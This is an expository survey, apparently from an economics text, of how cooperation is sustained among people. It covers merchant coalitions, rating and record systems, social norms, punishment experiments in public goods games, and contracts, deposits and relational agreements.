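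The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sold goods through agents in distant ports, who could easily have lied about the prices they got. Letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue describe many of these dealings. The economic historian Avner Greif used them to argue, in articles published in 1989 and 1993, that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired agents only from their own group and refused to hire an agent who had cheated any member.

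Greif also explained why a merchant would join a boycott on behalf of someone else. An honest agent risks losing future work with the whole coalition if he cheats. A known cheat has already lost that work, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an honest agent to keep him honest. Greif gives the example of Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem who was accused around 1055 of embezzling a trader's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

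In 2012 Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts as well as informal pressure, much as other medieval merchants did. Greif replied that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal role in that trade.

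*Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, still lists the case among the prominent examples of community enforcement. The letters show that merchants wrote to each other about how agents behaved and that agents worried about these reports. That fits Greif's theory, but it would also fit a looser arrangement in which each merchant avoided agents he had heard bad things about and sued when he could. To tell the two apart, historians would need to know how often the whole group boycotted someone, which is hard to judge from the few disputes that survive.

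A survey of two shantytowns in Lima, Peru, offers more systematic evidence that third parties can make people keep their word. Karlan and colleagues (2009), whose study Wolitzky summarizes, asked residents whom they spent time with and from whom they borrowed. In their model, Ben can safely lend to Ann, whom he barely knows, if both are friends with Carla, because Ann would lose Carla's friendship by not repaying. If Ann values Carla's friendship at 50 and Carla values Ben's at 30, the loan can be at most 30. With a larger loan, Ann could keep the money and compensate Carla for losing Ben's friendship. The survey supported this prediction: the weakest link in a chain of friends largely determined how much the chain mattered for borrowing.

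### What a record has to show

Gossip can't reach everyone in a market with millions of people, so buyers and sellers rely on records, such as ratings or credit reports. The simplest record lists what a person has done but leaves out what the other side did, so readers can't tell a betrayal from a justified punishment.

This flaw prevents the record from sustaining cooperation in the running example. Suppose each instance of cheating on her record loses Ann X points in later business. Cheating a cooperator gains her 2 points, so X must be at least 2 to deter her. But punishing a known cheat who is about to cheat her gains her only 1 point, so she will do it only if X is at most 1. No value of X satisfies both conditions, so a record that deters Ann from cheating cooperators also deters her from punishing cheats.

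The two conditions are compatible only if the loss from being cheated, ℓ, is greater than the gain from cheating, g. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that records of people's own acts can then sustain full cooperation. But such records work less well when people make mistakes. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies them in large populations where players come and go. Wolitzky reports that ℓ must exceed g by more than a trivial amount in that setting.

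Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion for players who see a few of a partner's past moves. They added a small number of people who follow their own fixed rules, and showed that constant cheating is then the only stable outcome if g is greater than ℓ. When ℓ is greater than g, people can cooperate with partners they have never seen cheat, sometimes cheat those they have seen cheat once, and always cheat those they have seen cheat at least twice. Heller and Mohlin also say that neither contagion nor the other mechanisms theorists had proposed match how people behave in experiments.

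Including the partner's move solves the problem. Suppose a cheat counts against Ann only if her partner cooperated:

| Ann | Her partner | Record of Ann's acts alone | Record that includes the partner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | clean | clean |
| cheats | cooperates | one cheat | one betrayal |
| cheats | cheats | one cheat | clean |
| cooperates | cheats | clean | clean |

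Each player cooperates if both their own record and their partner's are clean, and cheats otherwise. Ann now loses nothing by punishing a known cheat, but if she betrays an honest partner, she loses 2 points in every later round, so a δ of 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Heller and Mohlin proved that a record of this kind can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma.

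Other ways of including the partner can backfire. Suppose a record shows only that a deal ended in a dispute, because outsiders can't tell who was at fault. Ann gains 2 points by cheating and loses 3 each time a later partner cheats her for it. To deter her, a dispute on her record must lead to at least two thirds of a new dispute on average. But the same dispute also goes on her innocent partner's record, so it leads to at least four thirds of a new dispute in all. Because each dispute causes more than one new dispute on average, distrust spreads until hardly anyone cooperates.

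Records can also be too detailed. Wolitzky describes V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas's model of lending, in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did in the last few periods. When a default is about to drop off the record, the lender has no reason to keep refusing credit. Since lenders ignore the oldest entry, they come to ignore the next oldest too, and so on until no default is punished. If lenders learn only *whether* a borrower has defaulted in that time, they can't tell which defaults are old, and the punishment holds.

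A simple list of each person's own past acts is enough to sustain cooperation if people can punish cheats by refusing to deal with them. No one is tempted to refuse an honest partner, since that would mean losing a profitable deal. And avoiding a cheat adds nothing to a person's record that looks like cheating. This may be why a plain rating of sellers can work in an online market, where a buyer who distrusts a seller can buy elsewhere.

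### Ratings that people hold back or erase

Ratings help later buyers only if earlier buyers rate honestly. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels (2013) found strong signs of such retaliation in transactions from 2006 and 2007. According to Wolitzky's summary, the two sides' ratings were highly correlated, and sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative.

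In 2008 eBay moved to a system that in effect rates only sellers. Buyers could now complain without risking a bad rating in return, but sellers could no longer use ratings to warn each other about dishonest buyers. This was probably a small loss, since a seller who is paid before shipping risks less than the buyer does.

Sellers can still try to get bad ratings removed. In an earlier version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) mentions restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad reviews. He also cites a study of eBay by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, in which only 0.07 percent of reviews were negative, although far more customers were dissatisfied.

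Pei (2025) proved in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that people who can erase bad entries from their records almost never cooperate if they stay in the market long enough, even though cooperating would earn them good entries. Ann can always keep the record she has by cheating and then deleting the entry, so the value of her record never falls. By cooperating, she gives up at least 1 point today, so she will do it only if it raises the value of her record by more than that. The value can't rise forever, so she will cooperate only a limited number of times.

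Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.9 per round and will be in the market for about 10,000 rounds. She can always get at least 1 point a round and never more than 5, so her future payoffs are worth between 10 and 50 points. She cooperates only when doing so raises that value by at least 1 point, and once her record is excellent, she has nothing more to gain from honesty. The value can rise by 1 point at most 40 times, so she cooperates in at most 40 rounds, or 0.4 percent of the total.

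A longer future therefore destroys cooperation here, although it helps sustain cooperation in a fixed pair. With careers of middling length, some cooperation can survive in games like the running example. In the equilibrium Pei constructed in the earlier version, people who have never cooperated are juniors, and those who have cooperated at least once are seniors. Juniors cooperate with seniors to become seniors themselves, and seniors cheat everyone. If careers are too long, the market fills with seniors, and becoming a senior is no longer worth cooperating for.

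Being able to add fake entries has a similar effect, as long as honest people sometimes get bad entries by accident. Ann could have added today whatever entries she plans to add tomorrow, so the value of her record can only fall, and each threat that keeps her honest reduces it.

These results assume that partners can't see how long someone has been in the market. Pei points out that Yelp, a site for restaurant reviews, shows how many ratings a restaurant has but not how many people have eaten there. If customers knew both numbers, a restaurant with many diners and few reviews might look suspicious.

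### Starting again under a new name

A cheat who can't clean up a bad record may be able to abandon it by taking a new identity. If an online market treated newcomers the same as everyone else, Ann could cheat in every round, open a new account each time and collect 5 points a round.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proposed deterring cheats from returning under new names by treating newcomers worse than established players. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate for one round while an established partner cheats her, and newcomers are rare enough to meet mostly established players. If Ann cheats and takes a new name, she gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so the penalty deters her when δ is at least 2/3. The calculation is the same as for a round of penance between two partners, but here honest newcomers have to do penance too, because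 nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Dues also reduce what players earn in total, because a newcomer and an established player together earn 5 points when one cheats the other, and would earn 6 by cooperating. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can do much better than one with dues, however patient the players are. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also proposed giving each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace, and described how to issue it without revealing who owns it.

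People who deal with one partner at a time can escape punishment in a similar way, by cheating and then finding a new partner who doesn't know. Wolitzky shows that strangers in such a market can't all cooperate from the start, but they can cooperate later if each relationship begins with a trial period in which both sides cheat. A one-round trial is too short. Ann would gain 2 points now by cheating her old partner and lose 2 points in the next round, when she has to start over, and points in the next round are worth less than points today. With a two-round trial, she would lose 2δ + 2δ², which is enough to deter her when δ is at least 0.62.

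In this setting, a few habitual cheats can even help sustain cooperation. Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray showed in 1996 that leaving a good partner is riskier when some of the people looking for partners always cheat. With the right share of such cheats, ordinary players can trust each other from the first round.

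## Social norms and the punishment of cheats

Blacklists and boycotts work only if people agree on what counts as cheating and are willing to act when they see it. Social scientists usually attribute both the agreement and the willingness to *social norms*, a term they have applied to practices as different as queueing and blood feuds.

### What a social norm is

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a rule a social norm if people prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that most of those people think one ought to follow it (a *normative expectation*).

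Other kinds of rule can produce behaviour that looks just as regular:

| Kind of rule | Example | Why people follow it | Would they go on if others stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | using an umbrella in the rain | it meets a need | yes |
| Convention | driving on the right | they expect others to | no |
| Social norm | waiting one's turn in a queue | they expect others to, and think others believe they should | no |
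| Personal moral rule | not killing | they think it right | yes |

A convention can last without disapproval. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to drive on the left once everyone else was on the right. Queues need disapproval, because anyone who pushes in gains if nobody objects. Bicchieri cites an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose students pushed into ticket queues. People objected more than half the time, with anything from dirty looks to shoves.

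The same rule can be a norm for one person and a moral rule for another. Bicchieri suggests telling the two apart by the excuses people give when they break the rule. Suppose someone dividing money with another person keeps most of it, and explains that others are unfair too or that the other person will blame bad luck. Fairness was a norm for this person, because their willingness to be fair depended on what others did and expected. Someone who held fairness as a moral rule would not accept either excuse.

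A norm can exist even if nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, though other scholars have disputed his portrait of them. According to Turnbull, the Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour in return. They would hardly have done this unless they believed that favours had to be repaid.

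People can also be wrong about what others think. In the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed for a study in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm that most people privately dislike can survive this way, because each of them obeys it to satisfy the others.

### Do norms coordinate people or change what they want?

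One account of norms, favoured by the economist Ken Binmore, assumes only that people are self-interested and expect to deal with each other again. By the folk theorem, Ann and Ben's repeated game has many equilibria, from steady cooperation to permanent cheating. A norm leads them both to expect the same one. Neither then gains by departing from it, so even entirely selfish people will follow the norm.

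On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes what people want, even in a single encounter. Suppose Ann would feel so bad about cheating a cooperator that it would be like losing 3 points. Cheating Ben when he cooperates is then worth 2 to her instead of 5, which is less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If he cheats, she still prefers to cheat too. If Ben cooperates with probability p, she expects 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from cheating, so she cooperates if p is at least one half.

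The norm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating. Ann's feelings matter only if she expects Ben to cooperate, and she may go back to cheating once she has met a few cheats. Bicchieri uses this to explain why cooperation in experiments often starts high and falls quickly after some players cheat. In her account, some people follow the norm because they accept that others are entitled to expect cooperation, some because they want to please, and some because they fear punishment.

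Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms*, argue that the two accounts conflict and that neither explains how context affects which norms people follow. *Norms in Law and Economics* objects to the first account for a different reason, arguing that if norms are only regular behaviour, with no attitudes behind them, they are not really a separate subject from game theory.

Single encounters between strangers can help to distinguish the accounts. The players won't meet again, so a selfish player should cheat whatever she expects the other to do. If people cooperate more after learning that earlier participants cooperated, their expectations must be affecting what they want. Bicchieri describes experiments in which one group hears what earlier participants did and a control group doesn't.

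She also proposes a way to tell people who follow a norm from people who are kind. An experimenter would first find players who cooperate in single encounters whenever they expect the other player to, then let them choose between only two outcomes, cheating a cooperator or being cheated while cooperating. A kind person should accept being cheated if the loss isn't too large, while someone who was only following a norm of cooperation has no reason to.

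The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma mostly favours the first account. Experienced players seldom cooperate in one-off games or in rounds they know are the last. That alone doesn't refute Bicchieri, since norm followers also cheat when they expect to be cheated. But in the experiment by Reuben and Suetens described earlier, second movers already knew that the other player had cooperated, and those who cooperated did so mainly when more rounds would follow. The best evidence for the second account comes from what people will pay to punish strangers.

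### Who does the punishing?

In the prisoner's dilemma, players punish by cheating back, which doesn't lower their own score in that round. Other punishments involve some risk or loss for the punisher. Someone who confronts a queue-jumper risks a fight, and a merchant who boycotts a dishonest agent may have to hire a worse one. Suppose one member of a group of ten gives up 5 points to make a cheat behave, and each member then gains 2 points. Those gains total 20 points, but the punisher ends up 3 points worse off.

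Each member would therefore like somebody else to punish cheats. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others are called *second-order free riders*. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) write in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* that many researchers consider them one of the biggest obstacles to punishment surviving in evolution.

*Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2003) argues that legal scholars had exaggerated this problem by relying on tit for tat. Suppose a group follows a version of tit for tat in which each member cheats anyone who cheated in the last round and cooperates with everyone else. Ben has just cheated somebody, and his next partner is Carla.

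- If Carla punishes him, she gets 5 now. Her next partner sees only that she cheated, so he cheats her and she gets 0.
- If she lets Ben off, she gets 3 now and 3 in the next round.

She does better by not punishing Ben when δ is above 2/3. The rule has the same flaw as a record that lists only a person's own acts, because whatever deters her from cheating honest partners also deters her from punishing him.

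Mahoney and Sanchirico propose a different rule, *def-for-dev* ("defect for deviate"). Players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and letting a rule-breaker off is itself a breach. Under this rule, if Carla punishes Ben, she gets 5, then 3 in the next round. If she lets him off, she gets 3, then 0 when her next partner punishes her, so she no longer has any reason to hesitate. Def-for-dev works for the same reason as a record that includes the partner's move.

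When punishing a cheat directly lowers the punisher's payoff, the penalty for failing to punish has to be larger than that loss. *Norms in Law and Economics* concludes from Mahoney and Sanchirico's work that such a penalty is enough in principle, so third parties could punish cheats merely by convention, without feeling indignant.

But Mahoney and Sanchirico see another weakness in the theory. Carla punishes Ben because she expects her next partner to follow the rule, but Ben has just shown that not everybody does. The theory requires her to keep expecting others to follow the rule after seeing someone break it, much as backward induction requires players to keep believing in each other's rationality after an unexpected move. Mahoney and Sanchirico therefore think that law is needed to keep people cooperating, not only to get them started.

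### Punishing people who don't punish

Robert Axelrod had tried a similar solution in a 1986 computer simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). Twenty simulated players take turns getting a chance to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of noticing, and anyone who does can give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat.

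The players differ in what Axelrod called boldness, which is how high a risk of being seen they will accept, and vengefulness, which is how often they punish. Every four rounds, the program makes extra copies of the most successful players, removes the least successful and adds a few random changes.

Players lost points when they punished someone, so vengeful players tended to die out. Bold players then took over, and the norm against cheating usually collapsed. Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, under which players could also punish anyone who saw someone cheat and did not punish them. As before, the punisher lost 2 points and the punished player lost 9. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold every time.

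Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times, for a million generations each time. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm's success leads to its collapse. If everyone is vengeful, a cheat can lose up to 19 × 9 = 171 points to gain 3, so players cheat only when the chance of being seen is very low, say 1 percent. In the model, someone who sees a cheat and does nothing runs the same 1 percent risk of being seen by each of the 18 other players. She therefore loses about 1.6 points on average (18 × 0.01 × 9) by doing nothing, but would lose 2 by punishing. Lenient players score higher and multiply until cheating becomes safe.

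This leads to the odd prediction that a larger gain from cheating can help the norm survive, which Galan and Izquierdo confirmed. When they raised the gain from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. Players took bigger risks, so others saw more of the cheating and noticed who failed to punish it. At a 5 percent chance of being seen, a player who fails to punish a cheat loses 8.1 points on average.

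The metanorm also depends on harsh penalties for people who don't punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both these penalties and the payoff lost by imposing them to a tenth, the norm soon collapsed. They consider the lower figures more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who didn't complain about it.

Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results but differed from Galan and Izquierdo's replication on one assumption. In Axelrod's model, a player who often punishes cheats is equally ready to punish those who let cheats off. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm could not last without this link, because some players would obey the norm but leave others to enforce it. *The evolution of metanorms* separated the two tendencies and found that the link wasn't necessary.

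### Expelling cheats when the end is known

Threatening to cheat back in a known last round is useless, because everyone will cheat then anyway. But a group can still exclude a cheat from that round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, showed that such exclusion can sustain cooperation until the round before the last.

A fable about a tribe that hunts in a group illustrates how social norms punish cheats. One man, Uurguu, stays away from the hunt. He then points out that the others would do better to forgive him, since they will have less meat if they drive him out, but they expel him immediately.

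Suppose the members of a group each get 3 when all cooperate and 1 when all cheat, and anyone can gain 2 by cheating. There are three rounds, and nobody discounts the future. At the start of each round, members can vote to expel people for that round, and one vote is enough to expel someone. An expelled member gets −2.

1. In round three everyone cheats and gets 1, however many members there are. Expelling someone before this round therefore costs the others nothing, and the threat to do so is credible.
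2. A member who cheats in round two gains 2 but gets −2 instead of 1 in round three, a loss of 3. So nobody cheats in round two.
3. A member who cheats in round one faces expulsion from round two. This does hurt the others, because a smaller group of cooperators produces less per head. But anyone who fails to vote for expulsion has also broken the rules, and the others will expel that person from round three.

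The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds. Expulsion gives people something to lose at the end, as the threat to quarrel did in the earlier two-round game. It also sustains cooperation in very short games, whereas a small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player does so only in long ones.

The result holds only if being expelled is worse than belonging to a group of cheats, and the difference must exceed what a member can gain by cheating. The size of the group must also not matter when everyone cheats. Cartels don't fit the model because they usually can't throw a price cutter out of the industry, and if they could, their members would be glad to lose honest competitors too.

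Voting must also not reduce a member's payoff. Before the last round, members gain nothing by expelling a cheat, so even a tiny loss from voting would stop them, and cooperation would unravel from there. But Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that if members get a tiny satisfaction from punishing wrongdoers, cooperation until the next-to-last round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without that satisfaction, the group might also cheat throughout and never expel anyone. The two accounts of norms are therefore compatible. Self-interest explains most of the cooperation, but it leaves members indifferent about expelling a cheat before the last round, and a slight moral motive is enough to make them do it.

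Expulsion can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. In another of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six people play two rounds and can follow either a harmful custom or a better practice. Each gets 25 in a round where everyone follows the custom and 100 in a round where everyone abandons it. Someone who abandons it alone gets 40, but then faces expulsion and loses 150 as a result. So they all follow the custom in the first round and abandon it in the second, and each ends up with 125 instead of 200. For example, employers might keep refusing to hire black workers for fear that others will otherwise stop trading with them.

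### Talk and fines in a shared resource

Fishermen who share a fishing ground face a problem like the prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by catching more, but if they all do, the catch shrinks. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) questioned the common view that only an outside authority can make people keep an agreement in such cases.

They had groups of eight students share a simulated resource over many rounds. The more tokens the group put into it, the less each additional token earned. Ostrom and colleagues compared groups that could talk, groups that could pay to fine each other, and groups that could do both. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain from the resource the groups obtained when each student had 25 tokens per round:

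| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fines and their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

When students could fine each other but not talk, they used the resource more carefully, but they spent and lost so much on fines that they ended up worse off than without them. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines hardly needed to use them, though the groups that made this choice may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that talked and decided against fines obtained only 56 percent.

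Talking can change both of the beliefs in Bicchieri's definition, because people learn what the others intend to do and what they will regard as cheating. A selfish player's incentives stay the same, since nobody has to keep a promise.

### Paying to punish strangers

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would punish cheats when they could not talk to each other. In groups of four, each person received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the group gained 0.6. Each member earned 32 if everyone contributed everything and kept 20 if nobody contributed anything.

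Participants played ten rounds like this and ten in which, after seeing the contributions, they could also pay to reduce each other's earnings. Some stayed in the same group, and for others the computer formed new groups every round. On average, they contributed these shares of their tokens:

| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same members every round | 38% | 85% |
| New members every round | 19% | 58% |

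Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment, but held steady or rose with it. People who contributed less than the rest of their group received the most punishment.

A selfish player would not punish when the groups change, because if the cheat behaves better afterwards, mostly other people benefit. In a later experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002), nobody met the same person twice, yet many people still paid to punish. This supports the view that norms change what people want. Binmore's side can reply that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday life, where they usually do meet again. If so, they should punish strangers less as they gain experience. Ten rounds are too few to rule out this explanation, though the high contributions in the last rounds suggest that participants still expected punishment.

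### When people punish the wrong person

People in experiments like these can punish anyone, not only cheats. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 people, mostly students, from 16 participant pools around the world. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and everyone stayed in the same group for ten rounds.

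In every city, people punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also often punished those who contributed as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. It was rare in cities like Boston and Melbourne and common in cities like Athens and Muscat. When punishment was available, participants contributed on average 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

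Some of this punishment was probably revenge. The players couldn't see who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was a high contributor and retaliate in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in societies where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 places to compare, they could not show that either was the cause.

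The results suggest that to sustain cooperation, people must agree on who deserves punishment as well as have the means to punish. This undermines a simple reading of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, that the means are enough. Theories that assume everyone punishes by the same rule, including Mahoney and Sanchirico's, take that agreement for granted.

### Does punishment pay for itself?

Punishment destroys wealth. When a player spends one token to take three from somebody else, the group loses four. If punishment increases cooperation only a little, the group would have been better off without it, as happened to the students who could fine one another but not talk.

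Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, found a similar result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave players a third move, punishment, which cost the punisher a little and the other player more. People cooperated more often when they had this option, but on average they earned no more. The players who earned the most seldom punished. They usually responded to a cheat by cheating back, which cost them less.

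Most experiments ended after about ten rounds. Punishment costs the most at the start, when free riders are still learning that they will be punished, and its benefits come later. Suppose each member of a group loses 5 tokens per round to punishment for six rounds, and then gains 3 per round from better cooperation. Each member has lost 30 tokens by the end of round six and breaks even only in round sixteen.

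Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*. They put 207 people into groups of three that played 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. In the short games, punishment raised contributions but not earnings. In the long games, groups with punishment eventually earned considerably more than groups without it, because they kept contributing and seldom had to punish anyone. The objection from Herrmann and colleagues still stands, since the participants were students in Nottingham, one of the places where antisocial punishment was rare.

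A much larger study suggests that each side was right about some games. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand, Duncan Watts and Abdullah Almaatouq varied 14 features of the common-pot game at once, including the number of rounds and whether players could talk. About 7,100 people took part in 360 versions of the game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent.

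Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect on earnings, ahead of the length of the game. Most of the game's features also influenced each other's effects, so a result from one version often doesn't apply to another. An experimenter who tested only one version could have found that punishment makes groups much richer or much poorer, depending on the version.

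## Contracts that change the payoffs

In those experiments, players decided after the fact whom to punish and how hard. A contract specifies both in advance. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that whoever cheats will pay a penalty F, which a court or an arbitrator collects. This example sets aside for now the question of who makes the court enforce the contract. Some cheats escape the penalty, so if the court collects with probability p, a cheat expects to lose pF.

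| Ben's move | Ann gets by cooperating | Ann gets by cheating | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 | 5 − pF | pF is above 2 |
| cheats | 0 | 1 − pF | pF is above 1 |

Once pF exceeds 2, Ann does better by cooperating whatever Ben does, as she did with the fine of 2.5 described earlier. The contract therefore works even in a single encounter or a known last round. If they play a fixed number of rounds, both will cooperate in the last round and therefore, by backward induction, in every round before it. The penalty must be larger when collection is less reliable. If the court catches one cheat in four, F must exceed 8.

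A penalty between 1 and 2 rules out steady mutual cheating but doesn't bring steady cooperation. At pF = 1.5, Ann gets 3.5 by cheating a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so she would cheat. But if Ben cheats, she gets −0.5 by cheating too and 0 by cooperating, so she would cooperate. Each wants to do the opposite of the other, a situation game theorists call *chicken*. In one equilibrium Ann cheats and Ben cooperates, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each cooperates at random half the time and averages only 1.5.

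In other games, a moderate penalty can leave a problem of trust instead. Suppose the payoff for being cheated is −2 instead of 0, so that cheating gains Ann 3 points if Ben cheats and still gains her 2 if he cooperates. With pF at 2.5, Ann wants to cooperate if Ben cooperates and cheat if he cheats.

None of this changes if the court gives the penalty to the victim as damages. The damages Ann receives depend only on Ben's move, so she has the same reasons to cooperate or cheat. She just loses less when he cheats her.

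### Small penalties in a long relationship

A penalty too small to prevent cheating in a single encounter can still help partners who meet again. Suppose both play grim trigger and the court penalizes every cheat, including those that follow the breakdown of cooperation. Ann now gains 2 − pF by cheating today. In every later round she gets 1 − pF instead of 3, a loss of 2 + pF. Cooperation is an equilibrium when

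2 − pF ≤ δ(2 + pF)/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (2 − pF)/4.

Without a penalty, this is the original patience condition, δ ≥ 1/2. The minimum δ falls to 3/8 at pF = 0.5 and to 1/4 at pF = 1. The penalty helps by making cheating less tempting and by lowering payoffs after cooperation breaks down.

The formula holds only up to pF = 1. Above that, neither player would keep cheating against a partner who cheats, so grim trigger is no longer a credible threat. The partners can instead agree that whoever cheats first must cooperate from then on while the other cheats. Once this punishment begins, neither can gain by deviating from it. It deters both players from cheating first when δ is at least (2 − pF)/(5 − pF), or 1/7 at pF = 1.5.

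Small penalties also reduce how much trust cooperation requires. At δ = 0.6, Ann was willing to try grim trigger only if she thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that Ben would play it too. With pF = 0.5, she gains 2.25 if Ben plays grim trigger and loses 0.5 if he always cheats, so a chance of about 18 percent is enough.

### Deposits and hostages

A court can't collect from a cheat who has no money or has left the country. Ann can avoid this problem by leaving a deposit with someone she and Ben both trust, who returns it if she cooperates and keeps it if she cheats. If Ann and Ben each deposit more than 2 points, both will cooperate even if they never meet again.

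A smaller deposit D can support a longer relationship. Suppose a player who cheats forfeits it once and the partners never replace it. Cheating then gains 2 − D points immediately and loses 2 points in every later round, so δ must be at least (2 − D)/(4 − D) for cooperation to last. A deposit of 1 lowers the minimum from 1/2 to 1/3. If a court also collected the same amount each time a player cheated later, the minimum would fall to 1/4.

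If Ben holds the deposit, he may accuse Ann of cheating so that he can keep it. A *hostage* is something worth more to the giver than to the holder. For example, rulers sent their own children to a rival's court to guarantee a treaty. If Ann leaves Ben a family ring that is worth 3 points to her and nothing to him, she has a reason to cooperate and he has no reason to keep the ring. But the ring won't compensate him if she cheats.

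Businesses use similar devices. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) describes sellers who take large down payments and buyers who hold back part of the price until they are satisfied with the goods.

### Why contracts leave gaps

A court can penalize only what it can verify. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, give the example of a hamburger's taste. A judge could check the weight of the beef, but could hardly rule on the flavour. Even when a judge could measure what matters, the parties must think to put it in the contract. Macaulay heard about engineers at a car-parts manufacturer who specified in detail how a supplier should build some expensive machines, but forgot to require particular results from them.

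Paying for whatever is easiest to measure can make matters worse. The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics based on repair profits (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*). Mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. Managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, shifted shipment dates to make profits grow smoothly.

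Suing also costs money. Suppose Ben would owe Ann 2.5 points for cheating, and she would have to give up 3 to collect them. In a single encounter she won't sue, and Ben knows it, so the clause in their contract doesn't deter him. Macaulay lists drawbacks besides lawyers' fees. Managers and engineers lose days of work, executives dislike being cross-examined in public, and the two firms usually stop doing business with each other. Even a firm that wins may recover little.

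People can fill these gaps with a *relational contract*, an agreement they keep because the relationship is worth more to them than cheating.

### Paying enough to make honesty worthwhile

Klein and Leffler asked what would make firms sell good products if no court enforced their promises and customers could judge quality only after buying. They assumed that all customers find out when a firm cheats one of them, so the firm loses them all by the next period. Even this threat doesn't deter cheating under ordinary competition, where rivals push the price down to the cost of production. An honest firm then earns nothing extra from its customers, so it loses nothing when they leave.

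The firm therefore needs a price above its costs. Rasmusen recasts the argument as a repeated game in which a good product costs c to make and a worthless imitation costs nothing. Let r be the interest rate from one purchase to the next. A cheat collects the full price once, at the end of the period, while an honest firm earns the price minus c in every period. Honesty is at least as profitable when

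price/(1 + r) ≤ (price − c)/r, or price ≥ (1 + r)c.

If c is 10 and r is 5 percent, the price must be at least 10.50. At that price, an honest firm earns 0.50 per sale forever, which is worth 10 today. If it cheated, it would get 10.50 at the end of the period, which is also worth 10 today. If customers buy so rarely that r is 50 percent, the price must be at least 15.

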